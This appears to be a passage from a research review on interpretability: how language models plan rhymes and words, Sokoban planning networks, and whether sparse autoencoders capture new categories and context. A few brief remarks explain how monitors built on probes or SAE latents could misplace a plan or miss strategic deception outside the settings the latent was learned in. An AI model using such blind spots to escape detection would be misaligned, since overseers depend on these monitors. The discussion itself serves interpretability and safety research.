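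In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an", and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Some smaller models had similar features but did not use them enough to choose the right article, and making these features five times as strong often corrected it. This is forward and backward planning over one word. The planned item was again a stored word, since these features "simply represent the planned word" and are also active when the model isn't planning.

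The researchers tested the models on 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. It represented a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The researchers suppressed these features at the end of the first line and strongly activated the rhyme features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

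The researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word from two versions of the second line, one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme and one written without steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it complete each version. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing it, but the model produced the rhyme about equally often in both versions. When they stopped steering, the model still completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time.

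Their tracing of the features suggests that in most couplets, the rhyme has little influence on much of the second line. When features indicate that the line is about to end, attention heads retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a few couplets, the model may plan a short phrase. For instance, the largest model may already have a feature for "night" before it writes "in the night". Such features were more common in larger models.

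The results of the two rhyming studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line favoured the intended rhyme more than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a clear advantage over a line written for another rhyme. A small effect, or plans for short phrases in a minority of lines, could produce both results. Planning improved with size in the Qwen models, so Hanna and Ameisen's negative result may not apply to much larger models.

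### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, comparing what they could read at the line break with what the models used there. On couplets, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, which was about eight tokens away on average. On general text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, the probe worked clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

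The researchers then used activation patching. They paired first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". They replaced the activations at one token with those from the other line and measured how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. When they replaced the activations in all layers at once, they found:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
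|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at about layer 30 and peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads that copy the rhyme between these two tokens accounted for most of the effect. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is large. Similarly, Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

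In the other models, the probe's success is weak evidence of planning. The line break probably contains the rhyme because attention heads copy information there, while the model keeps using the original word. A monitor that relied on the probe would report a plan in the wrong place.

These results help show what a plan contains because the swapped words are near-synonyms. Exchanging "grief" for "pain" changes the sound but barely changes the scene. In one successful case, the new line was "as though the sky had lost its rain", which has the new rhyme and still suits the sad mood. The sound can evidently change while the meaning stays much the same, as one would expect if the model stored them separately. But many of these patches worked in very early layers, so the model could also have used the changed sound to build a new set combining sound and meaning afterwards.

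Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the result from Claude in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46 percent in Gemma, but only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Jacopin first presented this as a replication, then corrected the claim after finding that the line break had no effect in either model. Intervening one step before the output shows that a feature can influence word choice, but it's hardly evidence of planning.

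The study does show that the size of a feature dictionary can affect whether the same model seems to plan with a rhyme family or with individual words. With a dictionary of about 426,000 features for the Gemma model, Jacopin worked with groups of features for words with similar endings. A dictionary of about 2.5 million features had a separate feature for each of 209 words.

A tool that describes activations with single words raises a similar problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives every token in the vocabulary a direction that indicates how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that token, now or later. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The strongest words inside the model included "orange", "lemon" and "fruit", but none of them appeared in the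 sentence. A category and some of its members can therefore be active together while the model writes about something else. But a method with one direction per token will show any plan as a list of words, even if the model also represents a condition that those words meet. The word directions active at one time account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, which leaves much room for other content.

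### A planner with an explicit goal

The puzzle game Sokoban gives a model more reason to group things by their use than poems and short programs do, because the player has to push boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the level impossible. Other researchers looked for planning in chess-playing networks in 2024, some of them with SAEs, but the Sokoban work gives a much fuller picture of a plan.

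Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. It isn't a language model, and nobody had given it a procedure for planning. The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and, if so, whether up, down, left or right. A second probe did the same for the player's movements.

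Both probes worked much better than probes trained on the board itself. Each had only 160 parameters and used the activations for a single square, so it could hardly have computed the route itself. Together, the predictions formed paths from the boxes to the targets. These paths grew from both ends, changed when a route turned out to be blocked, and improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

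The researchers also used the probes to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then steered the model's representations of squares on the short route towards "never" and those at the start of the long route towards the direction that leads along it. In the layer where this worked best, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases. The same method changed the routes of boxes in 80.6 percent of cases. Steering with random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 percent of cases for the player and 4 percent for boxes.

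Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a similar plan in a closely related network without using probes. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each covering the whole board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 41.3 percent when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5 percent when they did it to the 37 channels that aren't path channels.

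The network's weights show how it fills in these channels. When the plan moves a box right from one square, the weights raise the number for "right" on the next square to the right, which extends the path. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

These groups come close to goal-derived categories. The squares from which a box will move right may have nothing else in common, since one may be next to a wall and another in the open. A square can belong to the group in one level but not in the next, because membership depends on the plan. Changing a square's membership changes what the network does.

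However, the network learned these groups in training. It has permanent channels for each direction, and in each level it only has to work out which squares belong in them. Someone who always packs for the same kind of trip similarly sorts new clothes into a familiar category. To build an ad hoc category, the network would have to form a kind of group that its training had not provided, such as squares to keep clear until the second box has passed. Neither study tested whether it does this. Testing what happens without the goal, as Barsalou did with his stories, would also be difficult because the network has only ever had one goal.

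### Telling a composed set from two stored features

None of these experiments found a composed set. Most could not have recognised one, because two stored features that are active together can lead to the same choice of word. Suppose a rhyme feature adds 4 to the score of every word that rhymes with "grab it", and a second feature adds 4 to every hungry animal that might want a carrot. If there were only four possible words, the softmax function would turn the total scores into these probabilities:

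| Word | Rhyme | Sense | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 96.4% |
| habit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| donkey | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

The model would almost always choose the word that meets both conditions, although nothing in it represents the combination. So a good rhyme that makes sense is no evidence that the model represents the set of words meeting both conditions.

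Near misses are slightly more informative. If the features simply add up, a word that fits one very well can be chosen even if it fails the other. The Qwen models, which have separate features for vowels and consonants, do make this kind of mistake. The largest one rhymed exactly about 60 percent of the time but matched the vowel about 80 percent of the time, with near misses such as "craze" and "page". However, the model could also have learned loose rhymes from songs.

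A direct test would vary the two conditions separately. Researchers could use the original line about the carrot, replace "carrot" with "coin", replace "grab it" with "take it", and make both changes together. With x as the activation at the line break, they would compute

remainder = x(carrot, grab) − x(carrot, take) − x(coin, grab) + x(coin, take)

If the features for the scene and the rhyme are only added together, they cancel out and the remainder is close to zero. A large remainder would mean that the model represents something about the combination that neither part explains.

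A remainder still wouldn't prove that the model represents a set. A stored feature for "rabbit" would also leave one if it were active only when the carrot and the rhyme occurred together. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to add the remainder to a different run and see which words become more likely. If the remainder represents a stored word, "rabbit" and perhaps its close relatives should become more likely. If it represents a composed set, all the words that meet both conditions should become more likely, including rare ones, but words that meet only one should not. The test would work better with a common rhyme such as "-ight", because very few words rhyme with "grab it".

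Another test would be to remove the features for the rhyme, the scene and the individual candidate words in the layers after the remainder appears. Researchers would also have to stop later attention heads from retrieving the rhyme from the first line again, which seems to happen in most of the open models. If the model still chose words that met both conditions, something else would have to be representing the combination.

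The second condition should also come from a goal that is unlikely to have its own feature. For example, the prompt could ask for a couplet that rhymes with "night" and ends with something a child could carry up a ladder, which would allow "kite" but not "knight". Removing the ladder from the prompt should make "knight" a candidate and change the remainder as well.

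## Whether a fixed dictionary can express a new combination

A fixed dictionary is unlikely to have a latent for things a child could carry up a ladder. It may well have latents for "small" and "light", though, and a combination of these could describe the condition quite accurately. When somebody asks whether a dictionary covers a new category, they could therefore mean any of these claims:

1. The dictionary can reconstruct the activation in which the model represents the category.
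2. It can do this with only a few latents.
3. It has one latent that stands for the category.

A new category can have an accurate and short description in the dictionary without having a latent of its own.

Accurate reconstruction is a weak requirement by itself. In the language model GPT-2 Small, an activation has 768 numbers, and an SAE for it may have 16,384 latents. As long as 768 columns of the dictionary point in independent directions, every possible activation, including one the model has never produced, exactly equals some weighted sum of those columns. Real SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately because they allow only positive weights and few active latents. But a perfect description with 768 latents would be no easier to understand than the original numbers, so a dictionary is useful only if its short descriptions are accurate.

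### A fire and a flood

Suppose an SAE has a latent for "irreplaceable" and another for "portable", and their directions are perpendicular and have length one. The activations for four objects contain only these two properties:

| Object | Irreplaceable | Portable | Score in a fire | Score after a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Laptop | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
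| Piano | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spoon | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In a fire, both properties matter. The model could add the two strengths and save everything that scores above 1.2, which is the album and the laptop. After a flood, the model might have to choose which damaged objects to restore instead of replacing. Portability no longer matters, so the model could give it a weight of zero. The piano then moves from last place to second, and a threshold of 0.6 selects the album and the piano.

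In both cases the score is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) · x

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the two latents and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the goal. Things to save from the fire therefore correspond to the direction d₁ + d₂ and a threshold. The SAE reconstructs all four activations without error and never needs more than two latents, but neither latent stands for things to save or things to restore.

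The album's strengths are also the same in both situations, so its description doesn't show whether the model is dealing with a fire or a flood. The weights differ, but they belong to the part of the model that reads the activation, such as the query of a filter head. In a real model, the strengths may change as well. Song and colleagues found that an instruction strengthens the relevant properties of objects in a picture, so a flood might make "irreplaceable" stronger. A researcher could see this by comparing the two runs, but it would look like a small change in a familiar latent.

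### Combinations that get their own latent

An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion possible pairs and 47 trillion groups of three. No dictionary could have an entry for every combination, but some combinations do have one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

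The penalty in the training formula favours using a single latent for a combination such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, using both gives a penalty of 2λ. Their sum has a length of √2, so a single latent in that direction gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of only about 1.41 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to store the combination, even if the model itself keeps colour and shape separate.

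To see whether this happens in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the columns of another SAE's dictionary. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some only duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a complete list of basic features.

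An ad hoc category is unlikely to get an entry this way. A latent for "irreplaceable and portable" helps in training only if the two properties often occur together in the training data, and it takes up space in the dictionary that a more common combination could use.

An SAE may also make the opposite mistake and learn a latent for a combination that the model never uses as a unit. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* gives a hypothetical example of a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. An SAE might learn a latent for strategic deception because deception is common in these games, even though the model's deceptive moves come from a more general feature for power dynamics. A monitor that relied on the latent could miss deception in other settings. The SAE's penalty for using several latents would encourage this kind of error.

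### Where a weighted sum fails

Some categories are harder to express than things to save from a fire. Suppose someone wants a present that is "funny and cheap, or elegant and lasting", and an SAE has a latent for each of the four properties:

| Present | Funny | Cheap | Elegant | Lasting | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoopee cushion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Fountain pen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
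| Bronze garden gnome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Single rose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The two suitable presents, the cushion and the pen, have each property once between them, and so do the two unsuitable ones, the gnome and the rose. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, whatever weights the model gives the properties. If the cushion and the pen both scored above a threshold t, that total would be more than 2t, so the gnome or the rose would also have to score above t. No weighted sum of the properties with a threshold can therefore separate the suitable presents from the others.

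The SAE still reconstructs each activation perfectly from two latents. The difficulty is in reading the category from them, and a linear probe has the same problem. So does a single filter head, if the keys only hold the four properties separately, because its match score is also a weighted sum. A model could use two heads, one for each kind of suitable present, or it could compute

score = max(0, funny + cheap − 1) + max(0, elegant + lasting − 1)

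This gives 1 for the cushion and the pen and 0 for the gnome and the rose. The multi-layer perceptrons in a language model can compute such functions. If the model then adds the result to the activation, "suitable present" becomes a direction that a probe can find, though the SAE may still have no latent for it.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, try to solve a similar problem by changing how an SAE reconstructs activations. Their example is the coffee chain Starbucks. An ordinary SAE can give it a separate latent, which hides its connection to stars and coffee, or combine the latents for "star" and "coffee", which could equally describe a text about drinking coffee under the stars. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

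x̂ = b′ + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

The vector aᵢ is the usual direction of latent i. The vector bᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active, so "star" and "coffee" together can produce something that neither produces alone. PolySAE builds these pairwise vectors from a small set of shared directions to avoid storing billions of them. In GPT-2 Small, this made the SAE only about 3 percent larger.

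On four models with up to 2 billion parameters, PolySAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. It did better than they did at classifying texts by topic, sentiment and other properties using only the most informative latent. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was about 8 points higher on average, but less than 5 points higher on Gemma-2-2B, the newest model. The strength of the pair terms had almost no correlation (.06) with how often the two latents were active together, so these terms do more than record common pairs. But when another language model rated 70,000 of the pairs with a noticeable effect, it judged that only 12 percent clearly expressed the combined meaning.

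In a steering experiment, researchers added the directions of two PolySAE latents to GPT-2 Small. For 21 of 27 concepts, this shifted the output towards the combined concept more than adding two ordinary latents did. With "Canada" and "oil", for instance, the output mentioned the Keystone pipeline. But the researchers added only the usual directions aᵢ and aⱼ and left out the pair term, so the experiment did not test whether the model uses anything like that term.

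PolySAE has a clear advantage for new categories because it has a vector for every pair of latents, including pairs that were never active together in training. But the vector for an unfamiliar pair may not match what the model does with that pair. The published examples come from texts in which both latents were active, and many, like Starbucks, are established names or phrases.

### Short descriptions of a task

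Experiments on task vectors show that a short description can exist even when the SAE fails to find it. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model continues with "slow". Researchers can average the activations at the arrows over many such prompts and add the result, called a task vector, to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. The model then gives the opposite of the word in that prompt.

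Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried to describe such vectors with SAEs for Gemma 1 2B, an older Google model. When they passed a vector through an SAE, more than ten latents were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had a noticeably weaker effect on the model than the original. One reason is that an average over many prompts differs from the single activations the SAE was trained on. A standard method that searches for better latent strengths with the same dictionary also failed to keep the effect with few latents.

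They then chose the strengths by their effect on the model. With θ as the list of strengths, they minimised

loss when steering with Dθ + λ Σ |θᵢ|

where the loss measures how badly the model does the task. Across several models, this removed 50 to 80 percent of the active latents and kept the effect of the original vector. Many of the remaining latents were easy to interpret. One latent for opposites was active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word. A group of translation tasks shared a general latent for translation and needed another for the language, so the dictionary could express these tasks by combining reusable parts.

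This is good evidence that a fixed dictionary can contain a short, effective description of a task. But the method needs examples of the task to measure the loss, so it can't reveal a goal that the researcher doesn't already know. The formula also doesn't require Dθ to resemble the original vector, so the new description may work in a different way. The tasks were also familiar. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that when a model rearranges familiar words, as in Park and colleagues' grids, the relevant latents may have less to do with the texts that usually activate them.

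The model also needs far more latents to work out the task than it takes to describe the task vector. In the middle and late layers of Gemma, the researchers needed about 500 pairs of a latent and a token type (such as an arrow) to preserve 60 percent of the model's performance. A goal may therefore have a short description at one token even though the model needs hundreds of latents to work out that goal.

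### Latents for operations

A dictionary may not need a latent for each new rule if it has latents for applying rules in general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents in three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. In one task, the prompt gave rules containing invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model had to apply the rules to a new name. In other tasks, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, find a label for certain words, or translate.

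For each task, between 4 and 78 latents were active in at least 90 percent of the prompts, whatever the words. Some of these latents appeared in several tasks, and none belonged to a separate set linked to facts about cities and countries. In one SAE, switching off the 20 latents for invented rules reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while switching off other latents that were about equally active reduced it only to 92 percent. The effect was much smaller in some cases. In another SAE, for example, switching off the five latents for copying reduced accuracy only to 96 percent.

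These latents help the model handle rules that it could not have memorised, but they are active for nearly every invented rule, so they can't distinguish "every storpist is a stopin" from the others. A monitor might therefore detect that the model is applying a rule from the prompt, but not which rule. The selection method also excluded any latent that was active for just one rule, so the study doesn't show whether the dictionaries contained more specific latents.

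The effects of these latents on the output are also hard to label. The researchers switched off one latent at a time in many prompts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. For 159 of the 239 latents they had selected across tasks and SAEs, the changes fitted none of the patterns they tested for. For another 74, the changes were spread over many directions. Only three consistently pushed the scores in one direction. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for an operation such as copying, which should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A test for latents that favour one particular token, like Nainani and colleagues', would therefore miss most of these latents.

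### Conditions held in a query

An SAE can also miss a condition because of where researchers apply the SAE. They usually train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Kharlapenko and colleagues also trained SAEs on attention outputs and trained transcoders on the multi-layer perceptrons. None of these tools takes a query as its input, but a filter head's query holds the condition that the head applies to a list.

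The model computes the query from the residual stream, so the two are closely related. If e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and W_Q is the matrix that a head uses to compute its query, then

q = W_Q x = Σ zᵢ(W_Q dᵢ) + W_Q b′ + W_Q e

This leaves out a rescaling step before attention. The condition could be spread over many terms in the sum, and then no single latent would reveal it. For example, W_Q could combine "irreplaceable" and "portable" into a query for things worth saving, while the SAE showed only the two separate properties.

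The condition could also be in e. SAE training penalises squared error over the whole activation, regardless of what later parts of the model use. Suppose the component carrying the condition is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and a tenth as long. An SAE that ignores it loses only about 1 percent of the squared length. But if W_Q shrinks everything else to a tenth of its length and leaves this component unchanged, the component will make up half of the query's squared length. An SAE with a high reconstruction score could therefore miss half of what the head uses.

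Researchers can check for this by computing W_Q dᵢ for every active latent and W_Q e for the error, then measuring how much each contributes to the match with the chosen object. They also need to let attention patterns change. Kharlapenko and colleagues held these patterns fixed when they tested whether latents that detect a task activate the latents that carry it out. This isolates the information that attention moves, but it excludes any effect that works by changing a query.

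### Combinations missing from the training data

All of this assumes that the dictionary has the right parts. An SAE may never learn to separate properties that always occur together in its training data. Suppose every irreplaceable object in that data was as portable as it was irreplaceable. The SAE could then store a single latent for both properties, in the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2. The piano has strengths of 0.8 for irreplaceability and 0 for portability, but its closest reconstruction along that direction has strengths of 0.4 and 0.4. This reconstruction would represent the piano as somewhat portable and lose half of the original vector's squared length.

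Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested SAEs on simulated activations that they made by adding up known concept directions. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data paired concept 1 with 3. The SAEs did poorly on the new combinations.

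There are two possible causes. The dictionary could have the wrong directions, or the encoder, which computes the strengths in a single step, could handle unfamiliar combinations badly. To separate these, the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best strengths h for each activation y:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

With the true directions in W, this method was about 97 percent accurate at detecting whether a given concept was strongly active in new combinations, in simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary in W, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the learned directions were far from the true ones, so the dictionary was the main cause of the failure.

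An older dictionary-learning method, which alternates between searching for concept strengths and adjusting directions, did much better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the activations. But with 10,000 concepts, it also failed to find the right directions and did about as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones, so finding the concepts at all was the bigger problem at that size.

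It is unclear how far these results apply to language models, where nobody knows the true directions. The researchers also tested Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma-2-2B, but on ordinary text classification with no combinations withheld, so these tests don't measure how well the methods handle new combinations. On Gemma, the older method averaged 95.8 percent, a probe on the activations 95.6 percent and an SAE 94.6 percent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

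Linear probes may have a separate problem. Results on recovering sparse signals suggest that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a method that searches for the concepts' strengths needs activations with about 920 numbers, while a linear method needs about 20,000. These rough estimates set unknown constants to one. Many language models have activations with a few thousand numbers, so they could represent concepts as directions that no linear probe can read reliably.

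One way to get better parts is to choose them in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains a dictionary on concepts the researcher specifies and reports that it can handle new combinations in the text inputs to Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. This suggests that a fixed list of the right parts can be enough to express new combinations. However, choosing the parts in advance gives up the chance of finding one that nobody had thought of.

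### Whether the effects of latents add up

In an ordinary SAE, the contributions of latents add up in the reconstruction, but their effects on the model's output may not, because later layers can respond to two latents together differently from how they respond to each one alone. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much this matters. In each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, kept different random subsets of them, removed the rest, and recorded the effect on behaviours such as copying a word or choosing the right form of a verb.

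They then tried to predict the effect of keeping a subset S with the formula

effect(S) ≈ c + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

where θᵢ is the effect of latent i and θᵢⱼ is the extra effect of keeping i and j together. They fitted the numbers on some subsets and tested them on others. Without the pair effects, the predicted order of the subsets had an average correlation of .978 with the measured order. Pair effects raised it to .996. These figures cover six behaviours in three models, so adding up individual effects seems to work well for simple behaviours and latents that are already active.

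It worked much less well for steering. On Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers combined 16 directions that others had published for improving answers to difficult exam questions. The correlation was only .587 with individual effects and .779 with pairs. The effects may interact more because steering adds content that the model didn't produce for that prompt, but the two experiments also used different tasks. A researcher who strengthened "irreplaceable" and "portable" together to create the category of things to save could not assume that the two effects would add up.

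Measuring pairs is practical only after choosing a small set of latents. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs, which a few hundred runs can cover, but nobody could measure 2.1 billion pairs. Knowing the pair effects also would not reveal a latent for the category, because the interaction happens in later layers.

The same study also gives some support to SAEs. The researchers compared the SAE's latents with other sets of directions that together contained exactly the same information. The latents' effects were closer to additive in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left about 2 percent of the variation unexplained for the latents and 12 percent for the other directions. Latents therefore seem to be better building blocks than arbitrary directions, even if they aren't perfectly independent.

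### The case for reusable parts

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that a new category should not have its own latent. Thirty properties, each present or absent, have more than a billion combinations. A researcher who understands the thirty directions can interpret every combination, whereas nobody could label a billion latents. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that researchers can understand neural networks only by breaking their representations down into independent components, because the number of possible cases otherwise grows too fast. On this view, a latent for "things to save from a fire" would be a flaw, much like the one for "blue square", because it would hide the properties that make something worth saving.

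This is a convincing reply to anyone who expects one latent for every category. It is less convincing on whether researchers can detect the category, because they also need to know how the model combines the parts. The album is irreplaceable and portable in a fire, after a flood and on an ordinary day, so researchers can't tell the purpose from a list of its properties unless they also find the weights and threshold the model uses to combine them.

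SAEs may still help researchers work out the purpose, because an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, while a probe can only look for a concept the researcher has already chosen. Researchers have used such lists to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers will click on it. Peng and colleagues point out that the best-known negative results on SAEs come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an SAE's latents did no better than ones that used the model's activations directly. In another with 500 concepts, simple alternatives beat SAEs at both detecting and steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after results like these.

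The same approach could work for an ad hoc category. A researcher who doesn't know about the fire could compare the objects the model saved with those it left behind. In the example above, the "irreplaceable" latent averages 0.7 for the saved objects and 0.4 for the others, and the "portable" latent averages 0.95 and 0.5. Together, these differences suggest an emergency. A probe trained to separate the two groups would produce a direction but no explanation of what it meant.

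This comparison fails for the presents because each of the four properties has an average strength of 0.5 in both the suitable and unsuitable groups, so no single latent stands out. The researcher would have to compare pairs of latents, and would then find that "funny" and "cheap" occur together only in suitable presents. A computer can easily check all 2,016 pairs of 64 active latents, but with only a few objects in each group, many pairs would differ between the groups by chance.

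## What fixed dictionaries lose as context builds up

Comparing the objects a model saved with those it left behind treats each activation separately, but a goal usually lasts longer than one token. If a prompt mentions a fire in its first line and then describes forty objects, the fire matters for all forty, so the model has to keep that information available throughout. But an SAE reads each token's activation without access to earlier activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that this makes SAEs bad at showing information that builds up over a text.

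### What the training formula assumes about time

The argument starts from the formula that SAE training minimises. For a text of T tokens, it adds up the same two terms for every token:

Σ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) ), added up over t = 1 to T

R is the penalty on using latents, such as the sum of their strengths. Researchers call the vector of strengths zₜ the code for token t.

Bayes' rule gives this formula a second meaning. According to the rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, multiplied by the prior. The prior is how probable the codes were before anyone saw the activations. Minimising a sum has the same result as maximising the exponential of its negative, so training looks for the most probable codes under this prior:

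P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × …

Probabilities multiply like this only when events are independent, as with coin tosses. Under the formula, then, knowing which latents are active at one token doesn't help predict which are active at the next. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active latents is about the same at token 5 as at token 500. Lubana and colleagues show that this holds for four common designs. In one of them, the TopK SAE, the number is fixed because the encoder always keeps the K largest strengths.

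For example, suppose a latent for "house on fire" has a strength of 1 on each of 500 tokens. It adds 500λ to the total penalty, as much as 500 unrelated latents that each have a strength of 1 on a single token.

But the data can override a prior. If every activation in a French text contains "French", the SAE can keep that latent active throughout, because the better reconstruction outweighs the penalty. The derivation shows that training does not favour continuity, but experiments are needed to show whether SAEs lose information about the context.

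### How activations change over a text

Lubana and colleagues took two measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a large public collection of text. For the first, they compared activations at the same position in many different texts. They scaled each activation to length one and computed

d = 1 / (average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs of texts i and j)

If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, d equals k. d rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the order of the activations within each text. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and need more latents to represent them.

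The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Suppose that each text is about one of 300 equally common subjects, and that by token 500 each activation consists of a single latent for its text's subject. Then d would be 300, even though one latent would be enough to describe each activation perfectly. Because d counts the directions in use across all the texts, it is only indirect evidence of how many latents one activation needs.

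The second measurement was how much of an activation's variance a weighted sum of earlier activations from the same text can reproduce. With 500 tokens of context, it was up to 80 percent. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so 500 random directions would explain only about 12 percent. Much of a late activation therefore overlaps with earlier ones. This doesn't show that the earlier activations can predict the late one, because the calculation uses the late activation to choose the best weights. Some overlap would also occur between unrelated texts, since all English prose has something in common.

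Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and a much smaller model, and tried to improve the reconstruction at one token by adding latents that had been active some tokens earlier. This reduced the error when the earlier latents came from the same document, but not when they came from a sequence of sentences pasted together from different documents. So ordinary SAEs leave out some information about the context, including information that their own latents expressed a few tokens before.

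### When similar states get different latents

A limit on the number of active latents can also make similar states look unrelated. For example, an SAE might represent activations that lie on a circle, like those for the days of the week, with twelve latents pointing in directions 30 degrees apart. If it can use only one latent at a time, it still reconstructs every point with a loss of at most 7 percent of the squared length. But it encodes an activation at 14 degrees with the latent at 0 degrees, and one at 16 degrees with the latent at 30 degrees. The two activations are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of .999, but their codes share no active latents.

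Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in m independent directions, and the SAE may use only K latents, with K smaller than m. One set of K latents can only produce reconstructions within a K-dimensional region, so it can't reconstruct all of these activations accurately. An SAE with a low error therefore has to switch to a different set somewhere nearby. It's unclear how often K is smaller than m for real activations, because m is defined around a single activation and d doesn't measure that.

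Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that real SAEs break up smooth structures. A manifold here is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as the circle formed by the days of the week or the curve formed by years. An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Shattering occurs when almost separate sets of latents cover different regions. In dilution, many latents overlap and partly duplicate one another, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

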